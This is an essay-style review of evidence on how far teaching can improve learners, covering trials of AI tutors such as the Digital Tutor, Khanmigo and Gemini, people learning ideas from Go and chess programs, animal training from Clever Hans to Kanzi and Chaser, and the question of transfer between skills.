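The best evidence for much larger gains comes from a computer program that predates today's language models. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a "Digital Tutor" to turn new Navy recruits into expert computer technicians in 16 weeks. The developers modelled the program on people who were experts in both the subject and one-to-one tutoring (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014, *Accelerating Development of Expertise*). They built it one segment at a time, testing and revising each one until it taught well enough. The program explained a concept and then set a realistic problem on the kind of computer system that the Navy uses at sea. It tracked what each recruit did and helped them find their own solution.

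In the final assessment, 12 graduates of the Digital Tutor competed with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 fleet technicians, whom the Navy had picked for their skill and who averaged 9.6 years' experience. The table shows the Digital Tutor graduates' lead in SD. A minus sign means they did worse.

| Test | Lead over fleet technicians | Lead over classroom graduates |
|---|---|---|
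| Troubleshooting | 4.19 | 7.98 |
| Written knowledge test | 3.11 | 3.54 |
| Interview with a review board | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Designing a network | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.52 |
| Security exercise | −0.97 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

Some of these gains are far above 2 SD, but the largest are partly a product of how they are measured. In one round of testing quoted by ZME Science, the Digital Tutor teams solved 74 percent of the problems they attempted, the fleet teams 52 percent and the classroom graduates 38 percent. The Digital Tutor teams averaged 3.78 points per problem and the fleet teams 2.00, with an SD of about 2 points in each group, so the lead on a single problem was about 0.9 SD. Luck evens out over many problems, so the same difference in skill looks much bigger when researchers divide it by the spread in total scores. Solving 74 percent of the problems instead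 of 38 is still a huge improvement after less than half the training time.

The comparison with experienced technicians is harder to interpret. After nearly ten years at sea, they significantly outperformed the new classroom graduates only in the security exercise. Either technicians learn surprisingly little from long experience, or the tests missed much of what they learn. A technician who has spent years looking after one kind of system may know it very well and still do badly on problems from across the whole field, which the Digital Tutor covered systematically.

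Other military programs suggest that much of the benefit comes from seeing rare problems often. Fletcher and Morrison describe Sherlock, which trained Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic test equipment. After 20 to 25 hours with it, technicians had improved at finding difficult, uncommon faults about as much as they would in four years on the job. A technician may wait months for such a fault at work, but a simulator can produce several in an afternoon, and it doesn't need to be more intelligent than a human instructor to do so.

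The Digital Tutor didn't clearly beat human tutors either. Fletcher and Morrison found that its pupils did better than human-tutored pupils on one part of the knowledge test, but not on the other part or on the test as a whole. The developers also couldn't find a suitable human tutor for the security part of the course, so they taught much of it as lectures, and the recruits did worst in that part. The program's success therefore shows how much excellent full-time tutoring can do for a technical trade, but it is little evidence of what a teacher better than any human could do. Each group had only 12 people, so the exact size of the gains is also uncertain.

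### What AI tutors have achieved

Language models can answer a pupil's own questions, which earlier teaching software could not. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard students two physics lessons, one in a class built around active problem-solving and the other with an AI tutor designed for the course. When tested immediately afterwards, the students scored 0.73 to 1.3 SD higher on the material they had learned from the AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, describe this as roughly double the learning gains.

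Ordinary chatbots have produced smaller gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Half could use AI (most used ChatGPT), and the other half could use only books and the web. On a test taken without help, the students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 SD higher. They were still 0.21 SD ahead on a surprise test a week later, though with a sample of this size that lead could be due to chance (p = 0.068). More students in the AI group than in the other group admitted to breaking the rules on the first test, and excluding everyone who did cuts the first gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, so its result is more trustworthy in that respect.

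In British schools, an AI tutor supervised by human tutors did at least as well as human tutors alone. Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi describe the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). When one of the 165 pupils got a question wrong, the platform gave either a written hint or an online chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others an AI model drafted them for a human tutor to approve or change. The tutors approved about three quarters of the drafts almost unchanged. On the first question of the next topic, pupils got 66.2 percent right after help from the AI, 60.7 percent after help from a human tutor and 56.2 percent after a written hint. The AI's lead over human tutors was only about 0.1 standard deviations, and it may not be real, since the plausible range runs from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage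 points.

Two longer trials found gains about as large as those from good human tutoring. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) studied pupils revising for science exams in England. After four weeks, those who used the AI tutor Medly for half an hour a week scored 0.33 SD higher than pupils who revised in their own way. However, 30.7 percent of the 929 pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group.

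In the other trial, in Sierra Leone, Google's LearnLM team and the organization Fab AI asked teachers to use the AI model Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.258 SD among 1,763 pupils in 48 classes. Half of the classes used the tutor and the rest did not, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their plans for such trials. All 12 schools were in one district, Port Loko (Ghahramani, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, 2026).

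Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that pupils typically gain only 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year. Education Next says that 2 SD is something like five years' learning at secondary level, or about 0.4 SD a year. At that rate, the same gain would equal less than eight months of learning. The result is impressive for eight weeks, but the figure in years is high partly because pupils normally learn little in a year.

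The longest trial, by Oreopoulos and Low, found the smallest gain. It followed pupils who were behind in mathematics at 18 schools in Tennessee for two years. Some year groups spent their daily catch-up sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. Other year groups had their usual catch-up lessons. The Khanmigo groups gained 0.06 SD more per school year on average and 0.08 SD more in the second year. Some pupils left the sessions as they caught up, and the estimated gain from a full year of sessions was 0.14 SD in the second year. Khan Academy without an AI tutor has produced similar gains, so the exercises may account for the whole gain.

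### Why do the estimates differ so much?

Across these trials, pupils tend to gain less from longer courses.

| Trial | Time | Comparison | Test | Gain in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | One lesson | Active-learning class | That lesson, immediately | 0.73 to 1.3 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Study without AI | One new topic, immediately and a week later | 0.28, then 0.21 |
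| Harrison and colleagues | About 2 hours over 4 weeks | Pupils' own revision | One exam topic | 0.33 |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Up to 12 hours over 8 weeks | Classes without the tutor | Mathematics | 0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | About 11 hours in the second year | Usual catch-up lessons | Standardized mathematics test | 0.08 |

Much of this pattern comes from the tests. A beginner can improve quickly on a small topic. Contractor and Reyes' comparison group improved 1.02 SD in a single session without AI. A standardized test covers years of work, so even a good month of lessons barely changes the score. Kestin and colleagues also tested students before they had time to forget anything.

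A good program can also appear to have no benefit if the comparison group uses another good program. In 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, teachers of the comparison groups used other practice software for at least some of their sessions. Medly was also compared with digital revision tools in some schools, which makes its gain more impressive.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) isolated the AI's contribution by giving more than 6,000 pupils the same practice software with or without AI help. Pupils with AI help were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, but they spent longer on each question and got through fewer questions. A week later, pupils with AI help did slightly better on the material they had practised, but only if the software had also made them master each step before moving on, and this gain was only marginally significant.

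How pupils use a tutor may matter more than how good it is, because a more intelligent tutor can write better replies only to the messages pupils send. In Tennessee, 96 percent of the pupils in the second-year records tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39 percent of messages were bare answers to the tutor's questions, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no change in how often pupils wrote to it.

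Pupils can also rely on AI too much. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish high-school pupils unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Oreopoulos and Low report that these pupils solved more practice problems but did worse than others in a later exam without GPT-4. The unrestricted version did the work for them, so they missed the practice of solving problems themselves. A version that gave hints instead of solutions avoided the harm, and pupils who used it scored 0.18 SD higher in the exam than those with unrestricted access.

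The chat records from Middlebury show a similar pattern. Students who let ChatGPT do the work handed in essays that graders rated 1.5 SD above the comparison group's, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than anyone else's. Students who asked for explanations kept most of their lead on the tests. Only six or seven students let ChatGPT do the work, though, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. Experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards using AI as a tutor provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four of them the steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD.

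Contractor and Reyes also collected results from 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). That is useful for something so cheap, but it is below the average for human tutoring and about a tenth of the gain Bloom claimed.

### Can people learn what only a machine has discovered?

All these tutors taught things that some people already knew. A superintelligence might also know things that no human teacher does, and board games are a small test of whether it could teach those things to people.

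In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a later program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had improved little for decades, but it rose after programs overtook people. Players also tried more new moves, and these tended to be good. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was greatest early in the game and that younger players gained more. Openings recur from game to game, so players may have improved partly by memorizing the programs' moves rather than understanding them.

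Go programs are poor teachers. They recommend moves and estimate each player's chance of winning, but they don't explain their choices or adapt to the person studying them. Professionals improved anyway, which suggests that a program that could explain its moves could teach them more.

Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to extract such lessons from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They searched its internal workings for patterns that influenced its moves but didn't appear in human play. They then trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each pattern and kept only the patterns it could learn. Four leading grandmasters chose moves in positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried some new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

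This is the most direct evidence that people can learn superhuman ideas, but the study had no comparison group and didn't test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games. The researchers also discarded any idea that the weaker program couldn't learn. AlphaZero may rely mostly on those ideas, or on searching through far more positions than a person can consider.

Some discoveries are hard to make but easy to learn. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding a group of its stones while distracting it elsewhere on the board. Another program, which researchers had trained to look for weaknesses, had found this one after strong human players had missed it for years. Pelrine studied that program's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. A superintelligence could probably teach people many such discoveries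 in medicine or engineering, where a short rule may take years to find. Other discoveries, such as AlphaFold's way of predicting protein shapes, may never be teachable.

### Which limits could a smarter tutor remove?

A smarter tutor could certainly diagnose misunderstandings and explain topics better. It could work out from a few wrong answers exactly what a pupil has misunderstood, then try an explanation no teacher has thought of. In the British trial, experienced tutors said the AI sometimes explained a topic better than they could have, and some learned new ways of teaching from it. A superintelligence also wouldn't need an expert human tutor to imitate. The Digital Tutor's developers had none for the security part of their course.

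A better AI tutor might also help with motivation. Today's systems often misjudge a pupil's patience. When tutors changed the AI's messages in the British trial, 44.3 percent of their changes were to the pace of the conversation, often because the pupil already had the answer and wanted to move on. A better tutor would notice this and move on. It could also choose problems that interest the pupil. Pupils may also find it less embarrassing to admit confusion to a machine. At Middlebury, students who could use AI enjoyed the task 11 percent more.

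But a tutor can't make a pupil want to learn mathematics. Some children in Tennessee asked Khanmigo for jokes or told it to just give them the answer. Pupils who are persuaded to use a program more don't necessarily learn more. Oreopoulos and Low describe an American reading program in which human tutors encouraged children to use its software. The children used it more, but their reading didn't improve. Bloom's tutored pupils were on task for over 90 percent of their lessons, compared with 65 percent in ordinary classes, but they had a person sitting beside them.

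Memory is harder to change. In a week, the scores of Middlebury students who had studied without AI fell from 56.9 to 50.0 percent on tests of the same topic, and the AI group's lead shrank from 7.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The two tests had different questions, so forgetting may not explain the whole drop. A good tutor can slow forgetting by returning to old material at the right moments, but each review takes time away from new material.

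Time may be the firmest limit on what a tutor can do in a few weeks, but gains can add up over several years. If 2 SD on a broad test represents about five years of secondary schooling, no tutor is likely to produce it in a month. A tutor that doubled a pupil's normal rate of learning would add about 0.4 SD in the first year and 2 SD in five. Saga's tutors came close to that rate for one year. If pupils gained as much every year and forgot none of it, five years of tutoring would add between 0.8 and 1.85 SD, so a tutor only somewhat better than Saga's could reach Bloom's 2 SD.

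Nobody knows whether gains would add up like that. Pupils might fill their easiest gaps in the first year and gain less afterwards, or each year's progress might make the next year's work easier. In a Tennessee trial, scores in the autumn after the first year with Khanmigo showed no detectable gain, but the first-year gain had been so small that the trial couldn't have detected what remained of it. The trial lasted two years, and most pupils ignored the tutor most of the time. No trial has yet given pupils a tutor that teaches better than the best human tutors and followed them for years.

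## How far can animals be taught?

The longest trial of an AI tutor lasted two years, but some trainers have worked with a single animal for decades. Animals are also a harder test of teaching than pupils, because they can't read, ask questions or follow an explanation. By the threshold set earlier, a trainer dramatically improves an animal only by teaching it a skill that the best-trained members of its species have never shown. Several famous animals seemed to pass that threshold, but some had learned something quite different from what their trainers believed.

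### Rewards and small steps

Trainers rely mostly on rewards. An animal that gets food, water or a game for doing something tends to do it again, but a trainer can't reward a complicated action that the animal never performs. Trainers solve this problem by shaping, in which they reward a rough attempt, wait until the animal makes it reliably, and then require slightly more.

Many laboratories now use computers to automate shaping. A rat works in a box with several holes, sensors detect where it puts its nose, and a program delivers drops of water and makes the task harder as the rat improves. The rats in *A rodent paradigm for studying perceptual decisions under asymmetric reward* (2021) had to learn to keep their noses in the central hole at the start of each trial. The required time began at zero and rose by 5 milliseconds after each success, so a rat needed at least 200 successes to reach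 one second.

The program also has to stop rats from collecting rewards without learning the task, since a rat that always goes left will be right half the time. In *Speed and Accuracy of Static Image Discrimination by Rats* (2012), the program often responded to an error by putting the correct picture on the side the rat had just ignored, so a rat that stuck to one side would keep making errors. These rats took between 29 and 108 days to finish training, with an average of 56. In *Collinear features impair visual detection by rats* (2011), one rat spent six sessions on a step the others finished in one or two.

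Trainers build longer performances by linking short actions, so that finishing one becomes the signal for the next. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) point out in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* that an animal can perform such a chain without remembering all of it. A long routine may therefore require very little memory.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, seemed to have taught his horse, Hans, to do arithmetic and tap out the answers with a hoof. Hans answered strangers too, and a committee that examined him in 1904 found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions they didn't know the answers to. Hans was right about nine times in ten when the questioner knew the answer, and less than one time in ten when the questioner didn't.

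Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads a little when it reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw their heads rise. Von Osten's arithmetic lessons had taught Hans to read people very well, because the reward depended only on when he stopped.

Since then, careful researchers have kept test animals from seeing anyone who knows the answer. When Lind, Vinken and colleagues tested bonobos on a touchscreen, the experimenter either stayed out of the bonobo's sight or couldn't see the screen. This precaution also distinguishes teaching an animal from doing the task for it. Hans's questioners were supplying his answers, as the buzzing earpiece supplied the dog's in the earlier example.

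### Apes and sign language

Early attempts to teach apes to talk failed partly because apes can't make many of the sounds of speech. In 1966 the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner instead began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee, Washoe. They moulded her hands into the signs and signed to her throughout the day. In a little over four years she learned about 130 signs, far more words than any ape had learned to speak.

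Washoe also combined signs. When someone pointed out a swan and asked what it was, she signed "water" and then "bird", which many people took to be an invented name. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, give a simpler explanation. She could see both water and a bird, and may have been naming them separately, as she had often done when asked the same question about each.

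Herbert Terrace's team set out to show that an ape could make sentences. They raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, from the age of two weeks among people who signed to him and to each other, and by September 1977 he had learned 125 signs. His teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs when he was between 18 and 35 months old. The combinations looked grammatical at first, because Nim seemed to follow a word order. He put "more" before another sign 974 times and after it only 124 times, and he put verbs such as "tickle" before "me" or "Nim" five times as often as after.

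But the average length of Nim's combinations hardly changed in 19 months, whereas children's sentences get longer and say more over time. His longer combinations mostly repeated the same signs. The longest had 16 signs, all of them "give", "orange", "me", "eat" or "you".

Terrace and colleagues then studied three and a half hours of videotape and found that Nim's teachers had prompted most of what he signed. About 39 percent of his replies, or roughly a third of everything he signed, only repeated some or all of what the teacher had just signed. The figure for children at a similar stage is 18 percent, and it falls to 2 percent as they get older. Nim also signed at the same time as his teacher in 71 percent of the cases examined, whereas deaf children rarely interrupt their parents. In a film of Washoe, the team found that each of her 35 combinations followed a similar sign or a prompt from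 her teacher. Terrace told Columbia Magazine that his team had been too busy watching Nim to watch the teacher.

The Gardners and others blamed the teaching. Nim had dozens of teachers, who drilled him in a small, bare classroom. Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager later compared drills with relaxed conversation and found that in conversation he interrupted less and signed more on his own initiative. So the lessons caused some of the faults on the tapes. But Nim didn't learn grammar in relaxed conversation either, and the films of Washoe showed that she also relied on prompts, though she had lived in a much more homelike setting.

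It is also uncertain how many words Nim knew. Terrace's colleague Laura-Ann Petitto thought a stricter count would give about 25 signs instead of 125, though others who looked after Nim disagreed. In *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, Terrace argues that chimpanzees can't even learn words. He thinks they use signs to demand rewards, whereas children also name things just to share an interest in them.

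### Learning what words mean

An animal may understand more than it can express. The strongest evidence comes from Kanzi, a bonobo born in 1980. His adoptive mother, Matata, was learning to use lexigrams, abstract symbols that each stand for a word. She made little progress, but Kanzi, who had been playing nearby, picked up many of the symbols without any lessons. His board eventually had 395 of them, according to *Bo-NO-bouba-kiki*, which also found that he didn't link sounds to shapes as people do.

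When Kanzi was eight, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave him and a two-year-old girl, Alia, 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for either to have practised. For most of the test, the speaker was out of sight and the people in the room couldn't hear the request. Kanzi did what was asked about 72 percent of the time and Alia about 66 percent. The comparison slightly favours Kanzi because he was six years older, and Alia soon far surpassed him. Even so, Kanzi had learned through casual exposure in infancy, which worked where formal lessons with an adult had failed.

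Kanzi's training also let researchers ask him questions they couldn't ask other apes. In *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls, elicit affect-based and object-based mental representations* (2025), researchers played him the calls of other bonobos and had him choose lexigrams such as "scare" and "snake". Only the alarm calls brought such meanings to mind. In *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents or objects* (2025), he learned to point out the person shown in a photograph. Four other bonobos began the same training, but two never pointed at people, and two made little progress before the researchers had to leave. Those four may well know where a hidden person is but have no way to tell the researchers.

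Irene Pepperberg worked with Alex, an African grey parrot, for 30 years, until his death in 2007. She taught him by letting him watch two people, one acting as teacher and the other as a pupil who competed with him for the teacher's attention. The pupil's reward for naming an object was the object itself. Alex learned to name about 50 objects, seven colours and five shapes, and to count up to six. When shown a tray of mixed objects, he could say how many were blue, or what two of them had in common, with about 80 percent accuracy.

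Chaser, a border collie, learned the names of 1,022 toys. Her owner, the psychologist John Pilley, trained her for four or five hours a day for three years, and she learned about one name a day. In each test, he put 20 toys behind a screen, so that she couldn't see him while she chose, and asked for them one at a time. She always got at least 18 right. Chaser was still learning when Pilley ran out of time to teach her more names, so even this record may be well below a dog's limit.

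Most dogs seem unable to learn the names of toys. Claudia Fugazza and colleagues (2021) trained 34 ordinary family dogs to name toys, and after three months almost none could tell even two names apart. A few gifted dogs learned quickly from the same lessons, so most of the difference must come from the dogs themselves or their earlier lives.

Many owners now give their dogs boards of buttons that play recorded words. *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations* (2024) found that, across many dogs, certain two-button combinations occurred more often than chance would predict, even though every board had a different layout. The dogs weren't just copying their owners' presses. The simplest explanation is that a dog has learned what usually follows each button, and it is still unclear whether "outside" means to the dog what it means to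 its owner. In *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?*, Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024) found that dogs tended to respond appropriately to words for playing and going out, even when a stranger pressed the button. One of the team's affiliations is FluentPet, which sells the buttons.

### Abilities that nobody expected

Good training has sometimes revealed abilities in animals that nobody had thought to look for. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) gave pigeons food for correctly sorting images of breast tissue into healthy and cancerous. The birds went from guessing to about 85 percent correct in roughly two weeks, and they did almost as well on images they had never seen. When the researchers pooled the choices of several birds, the combined answer was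 right nearly every time.

The same pigeons reached a limit on a harder task, judging suspicious masses in X-ray images. They memorized the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Without the test on new images, their trainers could easily have concluded that the birds had learned a second medical skill.

Rats are good at weighing evidence. *Rats optimally accumulate and discount evidence in a dynamic environment* (2017) describes 14 rats trained for about two hours a day on a task in which clicks indicated which side would give a reward. Because the rewarded side could change during the clicks, the best strategy was to give older clicks less weight. The rats did this about as well as possible, so a better trainer could have improved their performance little, if at all.

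Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, became famous in 2007 for outscoring university students at a memory game, though he had practised far more than they had. Five numerals appeared on a screen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. Ayumu succeeded about 80 percent of the time and the students about 40 percent. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) found that people could match him after enough practice, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) reached a similar conclusion.

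His performance is still remarkable for a chimpanzee, and it shows that comparing a trained learner with an untrained one is misleading. Most comparisons between people and animals instead favor people, who have had years of schooling in following instructions and guessing what an examiner wants.

### Can animals remember the order of events?

Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, argue that difficulty remembering the order of stimuli underlies nearly everything animals fail to learn. A listener who can't remember which word came first can't tell "killer whale" from "whale killer", and planning, imitation and arithmetic depend on order too. They collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In a typical experiment, a pigeon gets food for pecking after a red light followed by a green one, but not after green–red, green–green or red–red. Pigeons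 needed about 1,000 trials with each sequence to reach 85 percent accuracy, while people passed 95 percent within 25.

The lights themselves are not the difficulty, since rats learn to tell two single signals apart in 10 to 50 trials. Ghirlanda and colleagues suggest that animals keep only a fading trace of each light. If m is the strength of the trace, then

dm/dt = u(1 − m) while the light is on

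dm/dt = −dm while it is off

where u and d are the rates at which the trace grows and fades. Suppose both rates are 1 per second and each light lasts one second. The table gives the traces that remain at the end of each sequence, and the distance between them and the traces left by red–green.

| Sequence | Trace of red | Trace of green | Distance from red–green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–green | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0 |
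| Green–green | 0 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Green–red | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Red–red | 0.86 | 0 | 0.89 |

The shorter the distance between two sequences, the harder they should be to tell apart. An animal with such a memory should therefore confuse red–green most often with green–green and least often with red–red, and pigeons and dogs do. A longer first light should also make order harder to judge, because the distance between red–green and green–red falls from 0.57 to 0.37 if the first light lasts eight seconds. In one experiment, pigeons were about 50 percent correct after 7,000 trials with lights of equal length, but only 25 percent correct after 9,000 trials when the first was eight times as long. Guessing would have scored 16 percent.

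Across 68 sets of results, the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. That is impressive for such a simple model, but Ghirlanda and colleagues chose the rates separately for each experiment to match its results, which makes a good fit easier.

None of the 108 experiments involved apes, so Lind, Vinken and colleagues tested Kanzi and three other bonobos with blue and yellow screens. The bonobos averaged 2,370 trials each and were still guessing in the last 120. Five students learned the same task in about 22 trials. The bonobos' memory for a single colour was also short. Kanzi picked the colour he had just seen 85 percent of the time when he could answer at once, 71 percent after two seconds and 55 percent after ten, barely above chance.

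Kanzi scored between 61 and 63 percent on every sequence over the whole experiment, but these scores don't show that he learned the order. After each mistake, the program repeated the same sequence until he got it right, and the repeats counted towards his score. A bonobo that guessed, and switched buttons after every mistake, would score 67 percent without noticing the order.

In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) object that such tests are meaningless to an animal. Nothing about blue followed by yellow suggests pressing the left button, and an animal may never realize that the order matters. Kanzi's record makes this more plausible. He had matched symbols to pictures and spoken words for most of his life, yet he and another bonobo each took about 1,700 trials to learn to match one coloured square to another. If an animal takes that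 long to understand a task, its results may be a poor measure of what it can remember.

Reindl and colleagues therefore designed a test in which chimpanzees could see why the order mattered. An experimenter dropped food and a ball of paper into an upright tube. If the paper went in first, it blocked the tube and the food stayed within reach. If the food went in first, it fell through into a box and was lost. The chimpanzee could choose the tube or a smaller treat. One chimpanzee, Masindi, passed after 324 trials, many fewer than the bonobos had completed without passing.

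Children aged 3 to 11 took the same test. They were right 78 percent of the time when the order of events caused the result, but 52 percent of the time when the order only signalled whether a separate box held a prize. The causal version helped children aged 4 to 10, but 3-year-olds scored close to chance on both versions, and 11-year-olds did about equally well on both. So much of the supposed human advantage may come from years of practice with ordered information, though the children had only 12 test trials to work out the rule.

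*Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* (Lind, Wartel and colleagues, 2025) replies that the study confirms how badly animals cope with order. Only one monkey passed the training, and it missed the test because of an experimenter's mistake. Two of the three chimpanzees who completed the planned 300 trials never passed, and people learned far faster than Masindi. A fading memory trace might explain even her success. She also can't be compared with chimpanzees, because none finished the version without a causal link.

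Masindi may not have needed to remember the order, because the state of the tube reflected it. A chimpanzee that sees the paper go in can think of the tube as blocked, and when the food follows, it only has to know that the food is stuck. If Masindi did this, her success is consistent with the proposed limit, and shows how a good teacher can get round such a limit by changing the task to use an ability the animal has.

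### Is grammar out of reach?

Grammar lets people make and understand an unlimited number of new sentences from a limited stock of words. Two chimpanzees, Sarah and Lana, learned to arrange symbols into strings such as "please machine give apple". Terrace and colleagues think the chimpanzees had memorized the string as a whole and learned to change only the parts that affected what they got. Pigeons can learn to peck four colours in a fixed order, which could look like a sentence only if the colours were labelled with words.

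Kanzi and Chaser offer better evidence that animals are sensitive to word order. Kanzi could usually distinguish requests that differed only in order, such as putting tomato in oil or oil in tomato. Pilley later taught Chaser to respond correctly to both "to ball take Frisbee" and "to Frisbee take ball". A fading memory trace could explain some of this, though, because it also preserves some information about which word came last.

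The linguist Robert Truswell found that when a request named two things to fetch, joined by "and", Kanzi got it right only about a fifth of the time, compared with two thirds for Alia. Kanzi often brought just one of them. Truswell concludes that Kanzi didn't combine words into larger units, as grammar requires. Kanzi could also have forgotten the first item, or thought that one was enough. All three explanations would have to be wrong before we could credit him with a grammar like a child's.

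### Faster learning and further learning

With better teaching, Washoe, Kanzi and Chaser each did something that no member of their species had been shown to do before. Their achievements depended on a more suitable means of communication, an early start and thousands of hours of practice. All three count as dramatic successes by the threshold set earlier. But what they learned was what things are called and what follows from what, and many kinds of animals already learn such things.

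It can be hard to tell whether a lesson gave an animal a new ability or only saved it time. *Experimental investigation of orangutans' lithic percussive and sharp stone tool behaviours* describes an earlier experiment in which a young orangutan, Abang, had to cut a rope to open a box of food. He cut it with a sharp flake of stone after nine demonstrations and at least one occasion when a keeper guided his hand. In the paper's own experiment, none of the orangutans given a sharp flake had ever seen one used, but one of them still cut his way to the food, so Abang might have learned to do it without lessons.

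Apes' progress in grammar has stalled whether researchers used signs, plastic tokens, lexigrams or ordinary speech, with or without drills. Since such different methods led to the same result, the limit seems to be in the apes themselves. But the evidence is weaker than the range of methods suggests, because it comes from a handful of apes and all the lessons were designed by people with similar ideas about how to teach.

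A machine might find lessons that no human trainer would think of. Bak, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive optimal training of animal behavior*, propose an algorithm that chooses each trial for a rat according to what the rat has learned so far. The rat hears two tones and goes left if the first was louder or right if the second was. In their model, the probability that it goes right is

1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + hz

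The x's are the loudness of the tones, and the a's measure how much attention the rat pays to them. b is the rat's general preference for the right, and h is its habit of going wherever the last reward was (z is 1 if that was on the right and −1 if it was on the left). In a trained rat, the a's should be large with opposite signs, and b and h should be zero.

To predict what the rat will learn from each trial, Bak and colleagues assume that it adjusts these numbers in whatever direction would have earned it more reward. The size of the adjustment is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the rat's probability of going right. This is 0.25 when the rat is undecided and less than 0.05 when it is 95 percent sure, so the rat should learn about five times as much from the same tones when it is undecided. Before each trial, the algorithm estimates the rat's current numbers from its past choices, calculates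 how each possible pair of tones would change them, and plays the pair that should bring them closest to a trained rat's. A rat that favours the right, for example, will get more trials in which the correct choice is left.

Bak and colleagues fitted this model to real rats' choices, but they tested the training method only on simulated rats. They report that it could in theory be much faster than standard training. NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted the paper, published reviewers' comments alongside it. One reviewer called the method only marginally faster than choosing tones at random, but thought it more remarkable that the chosen tones completely removed the simulated rat's preference and habit, which random tones had failed to do after several thousand trials. In *Efficient inference for time-varying behavior during learning*, Roy, Bak and colleagues (2018) later developed better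 ways to track how an animal's strategy changes, which such a trainer would need.

Even a perfect version of this algorithm could only lead a rat to some combination of values for the a's, b and h. Its designers have to specify the combination they want in advance, and the method assumes that the rat can reach it. Real rats do learn to compare two tones after weeks or months, so the algorithm would only help them learn this sooner and with fewer bad habits. If no values of those numbers amount to knowing a grammar, the algorithm can't teach a rat one, however well it chooses the tones.

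## Does learning one thing make a mind better at others?

Each lesson described so far taught one thing, such as the names of toys, a topic in physics or how to compare two tones. A teacher who had to teach every skill separately would run out of time long before the pupil was good at most things. Training improves a learner in general only if it transfers, meaning that practice at one task improves performance on another. Transfer is called near if the tasks are alike, as when a car driver quickly gets used to a van, and far if they are not, as when chess lessons raise marks in mathematics.

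Suppose a person uses 1,000 skills, and an hour of practice raises one of them by 1 point and each of the others by t points. The total gain is 1 + 999t. If t is 0.01, that is about 11 points, compared with 1 point without transfer, so most of the gain comes from the 999 skills the person didn't practice. Weak transfer could therefore matter a great deal if it reached enough skills, but experiments could easily miss it because each of those skills would improve so little.

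### Monkeys that learned how to learn

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a long series of similar puzzles. Each puzzle had two objects, one of which always hid food, and the monkey chose between them several times before Harlow brought out a new pair. The monkey had to guess on its first choice, but could then see which object to choose on the second. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys' second choices were right 52 percent of the time on the first eight puzzles, close to chance, and over 90 percent of the time on the last 112 of the 344 puzzles.

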